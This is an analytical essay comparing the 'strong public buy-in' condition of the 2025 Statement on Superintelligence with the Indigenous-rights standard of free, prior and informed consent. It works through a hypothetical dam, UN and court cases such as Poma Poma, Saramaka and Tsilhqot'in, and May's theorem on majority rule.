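# Majority Approval and Minority Consent in Decisions to Build Superintelligence

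## Two standards of consent: public approval and Indigenous agreement

Superintelligence means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies aim to build it within the coming decade. Whether they should is partly a technical question about whether anyone could control such a system. It is also a question of who has to agree before a company or government goes ahead, and what happens to the people who do not agree.

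Campaigners against superintelligence say the public must approve any decision to build it. The law of Indigenous peoples' rights has a different standard, free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). This is the right of an Indigenous people to decide, without coercion, in advance and with full information, whether to agree to measures that affect its lands, resources or rights. A national majority cannot give that agreement on the people's behalf. Both standards oppose letting a few people decide without the agreement of those who will live with the results, but they require agreement from different groups, and those groups can disagree.

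### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for public approval is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced AI. Signatories of the 30-word statement want a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and the system controllable, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". A preamble lists the fears behind the call, from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security risks and human extinction.

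Both conditions have to hold at once. The ban would stay if scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe but the public remained opposed, or if the public supported building it before scientists agreed it was safe. Once both conditions are met, the wording allows governments to lift the ban but does not require them to.

The signatories come from groups that seldom sign anything together. They include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, joint winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, two evangelical leaders and the Duke and Duchess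 of Sussex. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed too, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Castanet's launch-day report, *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, describes the presence of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt by the organisers to reach Trump's political movement while his White House was trying to reduce limits on AI development. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

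The Statement gained signatures quickly at first, then slowed almost to a stop. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 on the day of release and almost 65,000 within the month. In late July 2026 the counter on the Statement's own site stood at 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gave a much higher figure in June 2026, 134,015, and did not explain the difference. The lower figure is the more cautious one to use because it appears beside the text that people sign and shows how many signatures came from Ekō.

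Neither number measures public buy-in. People sign because they want the ban, so a longer list is evidence of opposition. It is also weak evidence about the public as a whole, because the signers are self-selected and, even if all 134,015 were American, they would be fewer than one in a thousand Americans.

The Statement does not specify how to measure buy-in. A government applying the condition would first have to choose a measure, such as an opinion poll, a referendum, or a vote in the legislature after an election fought on the issue. It would then need a threshold, because 51 per cent is a majority but few people would call it a strong one. It would also have to decide whether one favourable result was final or whether the public could change its mind during construction.

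It is just as unclear whose public counts. A company in California could train a system that affects everyone alive, and the text doesn't specify whether Californians, Americans or humanity would have to approve. The launch announcement conflates Americans with humanity. The institute had commissioned a national poll of Americans, and in Hardin its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complains that no developer "has been asking humanity if this is OK", then adds that the institute did ask.

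The definition of the superintelligence to be approved also varies between accounts. The Statement's preamble describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The launch announcement sets a lower bar of "most cognitive tasks", and Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI that is "vastly more capable than humans". Someone might accept a system that meets one of these descriptions but refuse one that meets another.

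The Statement is only thirty words long, and it would be unfair to judge it as a statute. According to the preamble, its purpose is to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. In the blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, written when the Statement had 32,214 signatures, thezvi defends the text on that ground and argues that creating such knowledge need not involve asking for any particular policy. Some of the people who made the list of signatories remarkable would probably not have signed a text with a voting threshold. The signatories also seem to give the two conditions different weight. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the Statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which covers only the first condition. Bengio, in the same announcement,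 wanted to make sure that the public had "a much stronger say" in decisions about the collective future.

The gap matters more once politicians try to turn the demand into law, as some have begun to do. In September 2026, Miotti reported in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the British MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit superintelligence, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced legislation to do the same in the United States. Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for such a ban. Another member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, has since called for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

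Later campaign texts also do not specify how to measure the second condition, strong public buy-in. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute endorsed alongside groups as different as the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders, repeats both conditions but slightly changes the first. In the wording that appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, scientists need to agree only that development "can be done" safely, whereas the Statement uses "will be done".

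The most detailed design for a prohibition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues quote the Statement and offer a draft treaty to show how its ban could work. They would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and have inspectors track the specialised chips these runs need. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues want changes to require the agreement of only a few parties, so that the council can respond quickly. They intend the halt to last until development can proceed without catastrophic risk,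 which is the Statement's first condition. Either government could consult its citizens before voting to relax the limits, but the council's members would be states.

### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples are, broadly, peoples who lived in a territory before colonisers or a later state took control of it and who have kept their own institutions. Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) rests on the authority they held over their lands before those states existed. Its main statement in international law is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (UNDRIP), which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. UNDRIP uses the phrase without defining it, and the usual word-by-word explanation comes from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

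Consent is *free* when an Indigenous people directs the process itself and nobody coerces it, bribes it or offers it a reward for agreeing. It is *prior* when the request comes well before anyone authorises or starts the work, leaving the people enough time to decide in its own way.

*Informed* is the hardest of the words to satisfy, because different groups need to know different things. An Indigenous people must at least learn the project's nature, size, pace, scope and duration, the reasons for it, and whether it is reversible. They should also have access to the main studies of its economic, environmental and cultural effects, in a language they understand.

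*Consent* is the answer an Indigenous people gives at the end of the process, and that answer can be a refusal. Consultation is part of the process, but a government does not obtain consent merely by consulting.

The right belongs to the people as a whole, who choose their own representatives and decide by their own customs, so consent does not require every member to agree. Some women's rights groups have criticised this. In practice the process can be slow and fragile. When UN-REDD, a United Nations programme to reduce emissions from deforestation, piloted FPIC in Vietnam, its organisers consulted local officials, recruited and trained local facilitators, held village meetings, recorded the decisions and then checked them. The facilitators were the weak point. They could explain the process in the villagers' language, but the villagers mistrusted them and feared they had taken bribes.

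UNDRIP brings FPIC to bear on particular kinds of act:

| Article | What it covers | The place of consent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Relocation of a people from its lands | No relocation without FPIC and an agreement on just and fair compensation, with the option of return where possible |
| 11 | Cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property | States must provide redress for property that others took without FPIC |
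| 19 | Laws and administrative measures that may affect a people | States must consult in good faith, through the people's own representative institutions, in order to obtain FPIC before they adopt the measure |
| 28 | Lands and resources that others took, occupied, used or damaged without FPIC | The people has a right to redress: restitution or, where that is impossible, fair compensation |
| 29 | Hazardous materials on a people's lands | States must ensure that nobody stores or disposes of them there without FPIC |
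| 32 | Projects that affect a people's lands, territories or other resources | States must consult in good faith in order to obtain free and informed consent before they approve the project |

The articles differ in how strictly they require consent. Article 10 expressly forbids relocation without it, whereas articles 19 and 32 require states to consult "in order to obtain" consent, and lawyers disagree about what a state may do if it consults properly and an Indigenous people still refuses. The articles also differ in scope. Most concern land or property, but article 19 covers any law or administrative measure that may affect a people, even if it doesn't affect their territory.

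Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is a much more developed standard than "strong" public buy-in. It specifies whose agreement counts, when it must be requested and what the people must know before they answer. "Strong" describes only the amount of support, not how it was obtained. A public that had heard nothing but advertising could therefore give strong buy-in, but its agreement would not meet FPIC's requirement that consent be informed.

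### A dam in one valley

Suppose a country of ten million voters plans a dam that would bring cheap electricity to the cities but flood a valley that is home to an Indigenous people with 4,000 adult members. The government holds a referendum in which everyone votes, and 62 per cent approve. All 4,000 voters in the valley vote no, but they make up only 0.04 per cent of the total. If none of them had voted, the result would still have rounded to 62 per cent.

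The referendum shows public approval about as clearly as a referendum can, but the government has not yet sought Indigenous consent. It has asked the nation, while FPIC requires it to ask the people of the valley. It would have to go there before signing any contracts, bring the engineering studies in a language the people can read, and wait while they deliberated in their own assembly. If the assembly refused, the 6.2 million yes votes would not make up for the missing consent, because the voters who cast them do not belong to the people whose agreement is required.

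Conversely, the valley's assembly might accept the dam on good terms while the nation rejects it as too expensive. The assembly's consent removes one obstacle to the dam but doesn't oblige anyone to build it.

Suppose the assembly accepts by 3,000 votes to 1,000, and the people's own rules allow it to decide by that margin. The people has then consented, and the thousand who voted no will lose their homes along with everyone else. FPIC protects the people of the valley as a group against the nation, but it does not give each resident a separate right to refuse.

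The Statement's second condition, like a referendum, requires the approval of the public at large. Once support is strong enough, it offers no further protection to those who still object. Yet the harms that the signatories fear would not be confined to one valley. People who believe that others are about to risk their lives and livelihoods by building superintelligence may feel that they are in the same position as the valley's people, and could easily go on to claim the same protection.

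Whether they can take that step depends on two questions. Does a norm that lets a small people withhold its agreement from a national majority support a call for that majority's approval? And if a majority approved building superintelligence, what would it owe to those who still refused?

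## What Indigenous consent protects, and how far it binds a majority

In the example of the dam, an assembly representing 4,000 adults could refuse a project that 6.2 million voters wanted. A rule that lets so few people block so many needs a good justification, and that justification determines who else could use the rule. If the people of the valley may refuse because they are few and keep losing votes, any other group in that position has a similar case. Most outvoted groups would have no such case if the right to refuse instead comes from having governed the valley before the country existed.

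### Self-determination and freedom from discrimination

UN specialists mostly give the historical answer. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is a panel of independent experts who advise the Human Rights Council. Its *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) derives consent from the rights to self-determination and freedom from racial discrimination, which the main human rights treaties already guarantee.

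Self-determination is a people's right to decide its own political status and its economic, social and cultural development. Movements against colonial rule relied on it to recover control of their countries. The right came to include the freedom to accept or refuse plans that affected a people or its resources. On this account, UNDRIP spelled out in 2007 what existing rights mean for Indigenous peoples, given their history, and did not create new ones.

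That history includes several hundred years of treaties between states and Indigenous nations in many regions, and some of the texts mention consent expressly. The Expert Mechanism cites the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, between the United States and the Oceti Sakowin (the Sioux), and Treaty No. 6 of 1876, between the British Crown and the Cree and other nations. Governments often broke these promises, but the form of the agreements still matters because the parties to a treaty are not voters in a single electorate. If French voters approved a reservoir in Belgium, Belgium would not have agreed to it, however large the French majority.

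The second ground, freedom from racial discrimination, concerns how states came to ignore such agreements. Colonial powers justified taking land with doctrines of discovery and conquest, which rested on the belief that Indigenous peoples were inferior and could not own land or decide their own futures. In 1997, ten years before UNDRIP, the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination called on states to obtain Indigenous peoples' informed consent before making any decision directly relating to their rights and interests. Asking the people of the valley for consent treats them as owners and political equals, a status the older doctrines denied them.

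The Expert Mechanism lists three purposes of consent. It restores a people's control over its lands and resources. It can restore cultural integrity and pride, which suffered when outsiders took sacred objects and human remains that they still hold. It can also redress the imbalance of power between Indigenous peoples and states.

Control of land and the recovery of heritage both presuppose that a particular people had something that others took or might take. Unequal power is far more common, but the experts want consent to correct the imbalance between a state and a people that already has a right to govern itself. Without that condition, unequal power would also justify a right of consent for small towns, trade unions and unpopular churches, all of which face a much stronger state.

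### Why ordinary politics fails these peoples

A government might reply that Indigenous citizens can vote like everyone else. James Anaya addressed this point as UN Special Rapporteur on Indigenous peoples' rights, an independent expert reporting to the Human Rights Council. In *Analysis of the duty of States to consult with indigenous peoples*, Anaya (2009) accepts that states should normally make decisions through processes that represent the public's interests, and that inviting comments from the general public often improves those processes.

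He gives two reasons why Indigenous peoples need a separate procedure. Some of their interests arise from their own cultures and histories, so other citizens do not share them. Normal political processes also usually serve them badly, because they typically have little political influence. The duty to consult them therefore applies when a decision may affect them in ways that the rest of society does not feel, even if the decision is a law that applies to everyone. For example, a new land-use law might have little effect on a farmer with a registered title but disrupt a people that holds its land in common.

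Some of these reasons would remain after reforms that removed others. The Expert Mechanism lists barriers that keep Indigenous people out of public life, including prejudice, poor education, difficulty in obtaining citizenship or identity papers, and low participation in elections. A determined government could remedy all of them. If it did so in the valley and gave the inhabitants their exact share of a 300-seat parliament, they would be entitled to about an eighth of one seat, because they are 0.04 per cent of the voters. They would still lose the referendum, even without discrimination at the polls.

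Equal participation in national politics can end exclusion, but it cannot give such a small people control over its own affairs. Anaya therefore treats self-determination as the deeper source of the duty to consult. He also appeals to democracy and popular sovereignty, which he contrasts with "government by imposition". These principles can support a rule that can frustrate a majority if one country can contain several peoples, each with a claim to govern itself. A national majority that decides for the valley is then imposing its will on another people, as the French voters would be if they decided for Belgium.

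### Peoples and minorities

The argument depends on the valley's inhabitants being a people. International law also protects minorities, but differently, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) covers peoples and minorities in separate articles.

Article 1 gives peoples the right to self-determination. A people may pursue its own development and dispose of its natural wealth, and nobody may deprive it of its means of subsistence. Article 27 gives members of ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities the right to enjoy their culture, practise their religion and use their language together with the rest of their group. These rights protect a person's way of life when others are deciding, whereas Article 1 lets a group decide for itself. An Indigenous people that is outnumbered in its country can rely on both articles, while a community of recent immigrants with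 its own language can rely on Article 27 without being a people.

The case of Ángela Poma Poma, a Peruvian farmer, illustrates the difference. She and her children raised alpacas and llamas 4,000 metres up in the Andes, on spring-fed wetlands where Aymara families had herded for generations. In the 1950s the government diverted a river that watered the farm, and in the 1970s it drilled wells upstream to draw groundwater. In the 1990s a project added twelve more wells to supply the coastal city of Tacna. Poma Poma said the project had degraded 10,000 hectares of Aymara pasture and killed thousands of animals. After protests, the authorities closed six of the wells, but in 2002 the municipal water company reopened the one that the herders considered especially harmful. She filed a criminal complaint, which failed because a state agency had not sent the court a required report.

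Peru defended the project by arguing that its water law gives priority to the public's drinking water. One regional department had admitted that the company was drawing the groundwater illegally but wanted the pumping to continue because the Tacna valley depended on it.

The case went to the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the ICCPR. In *Communication No. 1457/2006* (2009), usually known as *Poma Poma v. Peru*, the committee would not consider her claim under Article 1, because self-determination is a right of peoples and individuals can use the complaints procedure only to defend individual rights. It decided the case under Article 27 instead, and found that Peru had violated her right to enjoy her culture with the other members of her group.

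The UN Human Rights Committee accepted that states may promote economic development, but not by denying a community its culture. When a measure substantially interferes with an economic activity important to that culture, the committee asks whether the community took an effective part in the decision and whether its members can still live from their traditional economy. Effective participation requires the members' free, prior and informed consent, not just consultation. The measure must also be proportionate, so that it does not endanger the community's survival. Peru never consulted the herders, did not require an independent study of the effects on their livelihood and did nothing to repair the damage.

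Peru lost even though it took the resource from a few families to provide drinking water for a city, which is about as good a reason as a government can have. But Peru had failed on almost every point, so the committee did not have to decide what would have followed if the government had commissioned proper studies, asked the herders, been refused and then taken less water.

The decision also links the two articles by attaching a requirement of consent to a right held by members of minorities. The committee's wording covers "a minority or indigenous community", so a minority that is not a people might ask that its consent be obtained when a project would ruin an activity central to its culture. It would have to show that the activity was part of a shared way of life, and strong disagreement with what the majority has approved would not be enough.

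### A people that is not Indigenous

The Saramaka of Suriname are a people descended from Africans whom European colonisers enslaved and took there in the seventeenth century, so they are not native to the land they live on. Their ancestors escaped into the forests of the interior and set up autonomous communities. At the time of the case named after them, the Saramaka numbered between 25,000 and 34,000 and lived in 63 communities. They belonged to twelve clans, or *lös*, which trace descent through the mother.

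According to ESCR-Net's *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname*, Suriname granted private companies logging and mining concessions in Saramaka territory in the 1990s without consulting the Saramaka or obtaining their consent. Suriname argued that the state owned the land and all its natural resources, and that the Saramaka had an interest in their territory that the law respected, but no right to it.

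In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave the Saramaka the same protection as Indigenous peoples, although it found that they were not indigenous to the region. They had different social, cultural and economic traditions from other Surinamese, had a special relationship with their ancestral territory, and governed themselves by their own rules. A Saramaka leader, Head Captain Wazen Eduards, compared the forest to a market where his people found meat and medicine. The judges concluded that the Saramaka, like Indigenous peoples, depended on their land for their physical and cultural survival, and that the right to property in the American Convention on Human Rights therefore protected their communal ownership of it. They based this reading partly on Articles 1 and 27 of the ICCPR.

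Suriname also objected that special treatment for such groups would discriminate against everyone else. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights replied that treating people differently is not necessarily discrimination when their situations differ. A campaigner who wants a consent right for another group would need to make the same argument and explain how that group's situation differs.

The state's duties to the Saramaka depended on how much a project would affect them. Before issuing any logging or mining concession, it had to ensure their effective participation, guarantee them a reasonable share of the benefits, and have independent experts assess the environmental and social effects. In the passage that Anaya quotes, the state also had to obtain their free, prior and informed consent, according to their customs and traditions, for any large-scale development or investment project with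 a major impact inside their territory. In the text of the orders published by the legal organisation CEJIL, the court told Suriname to adopt whatever laws it needed to secure consultation or, "when necessary", the right to give or withhold consent.

*Saramaka* weakens the historical justification that this argument began with. Colonisation brought the Saramaka's ancestors to Suriname, so they can claim to have governed their territory for centuries before the modern state existed, but not before colonisers arrived. They can also claim that they would not survive as a people without it. This makes the ruling the most useful precedent for extending consent beyond Indigenous peoples, but it is little help to a group that has no territory or institutions and shares only its opposition to a policy.

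The ruling was also hard to enforce. Both ENDS's *Ten years after ground-breaking ruling the Saramaka are still fighting* describes the government of Suriname as very negligent in carrying it out. It also credits the ruling with raising awareness of tribal peoples' rights and leading Indigenous and Maroon groups (Maroons are descendants of people who escaped slavery) to join forces.

### Disagreement inside a people

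A dam or a mine can badly divide a people. The Expert Mechanism is firm that individual members cannot hold or exercise the right of consent. UNDRIP distinguishes between "indigenous peoples" and "individuals", and none of its articles on consent mentions individuals. The experts believe that dividing the right among the members would defeat its purpose. If each adult in the valley could refuse separately, one holdout could block an agreement that the other 3,999 wanted, and the assembly would lose the power to govern that the right was supposed to protect. A company could also buy out one household at a time if each adult could consent separately.

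Members who disagree therefore have to settle the matter through their own laws, customs and representative institutions. The Expert Mechanism advises a people to choose at the start of a consultation how it will decide, including what level of support will count as consent. It asks states to help the community reach a consensus and to avoid practices that might divide it, especially when its members are under economic pressure. Any record of the agreement should include the views of those who disagreed.

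Some peoples spread the power to refuse among several bodies. Under Saramaka law, each clan controls its own land, but no clan may sell it. One witness told the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that if a clan tried, the others could object and stop the sale, because it would affect the life of every Saramaka. But the Saramaka chose this arrangement themselves, and another people could leave the same decision to an assembly that votes by simple majority.

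A people's power over its own members has limits. Under UNDRIP, Indigenous institutions should respect international human rights standards, and the Expert Mechanism wants women, young people and people with disabilities to take part in the decision, partly because men dominate the governing bodies of some communities. These rules help dissenters to be heard but do not entitle them to win. Suppose again that the valley's assembly accepts the dam by 3,000 votes to 1,000. The thousand who voted no would have a complaint if the assembly had shut them out of its deliberations, but not merely because they lost.

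Members who disagree with their community's consent might also have a claim under Article 27, because the right belongs to individuals. A herder whose people had agreed to give up its water could still argue that she personally had lost her culture. *Poma Poma* does not settle whether she would succeed, because in that case nobody had asked the community. Her claim would be awkward, since she would be using a right to share in her group's culture against the group's decision.

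Under Indigenous consent, a majority within a people may overrule its own minority. This is consistent if the purpose of consent is to let each people govern itself, though not if it is to protect dissenters in general.

### Numbers or domination

Most of the Indigenous peoples who rely on the right to consent are heavily outnumbered, so the right seems to protect them against majorities. Places where Indigenous people are numerous can help show whether being outnumbered is the real danger.

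Inuit make up nearly 90% of Greenland's population but less than 1% of the population of the Kingdom of Denmark, to which Greenland belongs. In 1953, the Danish authorities moved the Inughuit, the Inuit of the far north-west, from their settlement at Uummannaq to make way for a US air base. The Inuit were a majority in Greenland then too, but this did not protect the Inughuit from being moved. Danish officials arranged the move to suit an ally, without any demand from Danish voters, and the Inughuit had no means of refusing.

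Bolivia is a harder case. In the 2001 census, about 62 per cent of Bolivians aged 15 or over identified with an Indigenous people, and in 2005 voters elected Evo Morales, an Aymara, as president. Yet in 2011 his government pressed ahead with a road through the Isiboro Sécure territory, home to several small lowland peoples, and police broke up their protest march. Many of the road's supporters were coca growers of Quechua or Aymara descent. An Indigenous majority and an Indigenous president had not given the lowland peoples control of their own land. Numbers mattered here after all, because a much smaller Indigenous population faced a larger one and a government that depended on the larger one's votes. The case also shows why consent belongs to each people separately, since neither Indigenous Bolivians as a whole nor Bolivians in general could consent for the lowland peoples.

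These cases all involve domination, in which somebody with more power made a decision that another people had the right to make. That power often comes from a numerical majority, but it can also come from an army or a large budget. Anaya notes that Indigenous peoples typically have less political influence, money, information and relevant education than the state bodies or companies they negotiate with. He is wary of letting companies run the consultation, since their main interest is profit, and he insists that a state remains responsible even when it delegates the task. In *Saramaka*, the immediate threat came from logging companies that held government permits and were a much smaller minority than the Saramaka.

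If the danger is domination, a people may need a right of consent even where no majority is hostile to them. A state might also dominate a people with the majority's approval, and in that case the right has to restrain the majority. The longest-running dispute about free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is over how firmly it binds the majority.

### The dispute over a veto

Many governments fear that requiring consent creates a veto, a power to stop a decision that no other party can override. Many Indigenous advocates worry that consent becomes mere advice if a state may proceed after a refusal. Both sides can cite UNDRIP, because Article 10 forbids relocation without consent, while Article 19 is much less clear about whether laws and other measures require it.

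Anaya reads Article 19 as making consent the objective of consultation, not as giving Indigenous peoples a general veto. They may not simply impose their will on a state that acts faithfully in the public interest, and they too must negotiate in good faith and avoid inflexible positions when a proposal serves a legitimate public purpose. But he thinks consent matters more as the stakes rise. When a measure would significantly and directly affect a people's life or territory, there is a strong presumption that it should not go ahead without their agreement, and in some contexts the presumption becomes a prohibition. UNDRIP itself prohibits relocating a people or putting toxic waste on their land without their consent, and *Saramaka* added large projects with a major impact on their territory.

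Nine years later, the Expert Mechanism took a stricter line, writing that consent "is required" for any measure likely to have a significant, direct impact on a people's life, land or resources. It cited the paragraph in which Anaya had spoken only of a strong presumption. Under a presumption, a government could still proceed without consent if it had a good enough reason, which a requirement does not allow. National courts have also moved towards requirements, though in narrower terms. Colombia's Constitutional Court makes consent mandatory when a measure would displace a people, store toxic waste on its land or put its existence at risk, and Bolivia's has recognised similar situations. Belize's Supreme Court held in 2014 that the government had acted unlawfully by granting concessions before obtaining consent.

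Anaya regrets that so much of the argument has been about whether Indigenous peoples can veto development projects, because he thinks consent is meant to make each side seek an agreement and to stop either from imposing its will. The Expert Mechanism complains that talk of vetoes undermines the legitimacy of consent. They have a point, because some peoples who refuse a proposal would consider a better one. A people may refuse because the proposal is against their interests, but they may also refuse until the government corrects a faulty process, or because they distrust a government that has never recognised their land.

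Evidence from Colombia suggests that consultation seldom leads to deadlock. The Expert Mechanism reports about 156 consultations there between 1991 and 2012, with opposition from Indigenous peoples in three out of ten cases and "favourable outcomes" for 95 per cent of projects. These figures come from different submissions to the study, which does not explain for whom the outcomes were favourable. A high rate of agreement may mean that negotiations work, or that communities expect the project to go ahead regardless and settle for what they can get. The same study reports that First Nations in Canada signed formal agreements for 198 mining projects between 1975 and 2015, and that some signed because they believed they could not object to projects they did not want.

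That last possibility is the reason not to drop the question of vetoes too quickly. Negotiators get better terms when their refusal would have some effect. In a case concerning Jovsset Ánte Iversen Sara, a Sami man, Norway's Supreme Court counted the Sami Parliament's participation in the state's favour even though the parliament had not agreed. The Expert Mechanism worries that such reasoning will discourage Indigenous peoples from taking part. They might reasonably stay away if taking part helps the government's case and withholding agreement does not hurt it.

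Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is best described as a consent right, meaning that a decision ordinarily may not go ahead without the holder's agreement. It comes very close to a veto for relocation and toxic waste, but is closer to a right to serious negotiation for measures with a minor effect. Between these cases, its strength depends on what a state must prove to proceed without consent.

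### When a state may override a refusal

Article 46(2) of UNDRIP allows states to limit the rights in the declaration under certain conditions. The Expert Mechanism interprets these conditions strictly and places the burden of proof on the state. A government that goes ahead without consent enters what the Mechanism calls "a legal grey area", where it can expect challenges in national and international courts and before the Indigenous people's own institutions.

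Canada's Supreme Court set out a more detailed test in *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), a case about land in western Canada over which the Tsilhqot'in hold Aboriginal title, a right of ownership based on their occupation of the land before the Crown claimed it. In one passage on the ruling, the Expert Mechanism writes that nobody may use such land without the community's consent once the law has recognised the community's right to control it. In another, it explains that the government may override a refusal in strict circumstances. The second passage gives an exception to the first, so quoting only the first makes the right seem absolute.

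The conditions resemble those that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights applies when a state restricts communal property:

| Test | What the state must establish | Where it must stop |
|---|---|---|
| UNDRIP, article 46(2), as the Expert Mechanism reads it | The limit is necessary and proportionate to the human rights objectives of society as a whole, and does not discriminate | Commercial purposes, private gain and raising revenue do not count as valid objectives |
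| *Saramaka*, from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights | Existing law provides for the restriction, which is necessary, proportionate and aimed at a legitimate objective in a democratic society | The restriction may not deny the people's survival as a people |
| *Tsilhqot'in*, as the Expert Mechanism reports it | The government has met its duties, including the duty to consult; the objective is compelling and substantial; the action is necessary and proportionate | The action may not substantially deprive future generations of the benefits of the land |

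All three tests do more than weigh the public's gains against a people's losses. With weighing alone, gains to a large enough public could justify almost anything, since a small benefit to each of ten million people soon adds up to more than the losses of 4,000. The limits in the right-hand column prevent this, so a project that would end the Saramaka's existence as a people fails no matter how many Surinamese it would enrich.

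*Tsilhqot'in* also requires the objective to be compelling to the Indigenous community as well as to the broader public. A government has to explain why people who have refused the project should still recognise its purpose as serious, which is easier for flood defences than for a casino. Showing how badly the rest of the country wants the project does not meet this requirement.

Even when an override is justified, the Expert Mechanism requires impact assessments, measures to reduce the harm, compensation, a share of the benefits and remedies for any rights violated. It adds that money may not make up for the loss of human life, sacred sites or cultural practices. Its members expect that large development projects will often be difficult to justify at all.

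The dam probably could not be justified. Flooding the valley would force its people to move, which Article 10 forbids without their consent. If the government invoked Article 46(2), cheaper electricity would be a weak objective, especially if part of the aim was to sell the surplus abroad. The government's case would be stronger if hospitals in the cities were losing power and no other site or source of energy could supply them. Even then, the reservoir would permanently deprive future generations of the land's benefits, which would break the limit in *Tsilhqot'in*. It might also break the limit in *Saramaka*, because a people that could not live together anywhere else might not survive as a people. A power line across one corner of the valley would be much easier to justify, even if the people refused consent.

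The referendum would add very little to the government's case. A vote of 62 per cent, or of 92, might help to show that the broader public found the objective compelling, but not that the dam was necessary, that no less damaging alternative existed, or that the people of the valley had any reason to find the objective compelling themselves.

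## What a majority's approval can authorise

A national referendum could not replace the valley residents' consent to the dam. Within a people, though, majority votes routinely bind those who lose. Campaigners who want superintelligence to wait for "strong public buy-in" rely on this ordinary authority. How much a majority could authorise depends on how it gives its approval and on why anyone should accept majority decisions.

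### What could count as public buy-in

An opinion poll is the cheapest measure of majority approval. A good one shows how a representative sample answers a particular question in a particular week. Respondents know that their answers decide nothing, so they have little reason to study the subject first. A company that relied on a favourable poll to justify building superintelligence could not claim that the public had authorised it.

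In a referendum, both sides campaign, every voter can take part, and everyone knows that the result counts. A yes vote would therefore be a decision by the electorate as well as evidence of its opinion, but it would cover only the question on the ballot paper. Someone who would accept superintelligence from a public laboratory but not from a private company could not express that with a yes or a no. Turnout also matters, because if half the electorate votes and 60 per cent of voters say yes, only 30 per cent of the electorate has approved.

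A legislature's vote has legal force, and the legislature can attach conditions to its approval and withdraw it later. But the vote is weaker evidence of what the public wants, because people choose their representatives on many issues at once. A party could win an election because of its tax policy and then permit superintelligence against the wishes of most of its voters.

A government can require a supermajority, such as two-thirds, in any of these votes. The word "strong" suggests something of the kind. Two-thirds approval would hold even if a fair number of people changed their minds. The requirement is also one way to protect minorities, because any group larger than a third can stop the measure.

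A citizens' assembly would show what people think once they have had time to learn. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose "consent assemblies" to decide whether companies may use personal data, for example to train generative AI, when asking each individual is impractical. Organisers would pick members at random to resemble the wider population. The members would hear from stakeholders, then decide whether to consent and on what conditions. This comes closer than any other measure to the "informed" part of free, prior and informed consent. But approval from a few hundred people after weeks of study would show only what everyone else might have thought after the same study. Ireland dealt with this problem on abortion by following its citizens' assembly with a referendum in 2018, in which about two-thirds of voters approved the change.

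Majorities in many countries would show that approval extends beyond the company's own country. The result would depend on whether approval was counted by country or by person. India and China have more than a third of the world's people, so most countries could approve while most people lived in countries that had refused.

A commenter on thezvi's post about the Statement asked whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to cars and mobile phones, had ever met its conditions. Probably none did, at least not through a vote. But many of those technologies spread because people chose to buy or use them, and somebody who disliked television could live without it. Cars and the chemical industry support the commenter's case better, because they harmed people who had never chosen them. Governments eventually regulated both, after seeing the damage. The signatories fear that superintelligence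 would affect everyone and leave no time for such correction, so they want the public to decide beforehand.

### The case for majority rule

If 40 people can overrule 60, each of the 40 has more influence than each of the 60. Majority rule avoids this by giving every vote the same weight. The mathematician Kenneth May made the argument exact in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952). He considered a group choosing between two options, where each voter prefers one of them or is indifferent, and set four conditions for the voting rule:

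- It gives a definite result, either a winner or a tie, whatever the voters prefer.
- It is anonymous: if two voters exchange ballots, the result stays the same.
- It is neutral between the options: if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- It is positively responsive: if an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards it while nobody else changes, that option wins.

May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Giving computer scientists two votes each would break anonymity. Requiring two-thirds approval to build superintelligence would break neutrality, because 60 per cent support would be enough to block building but not to approve it.

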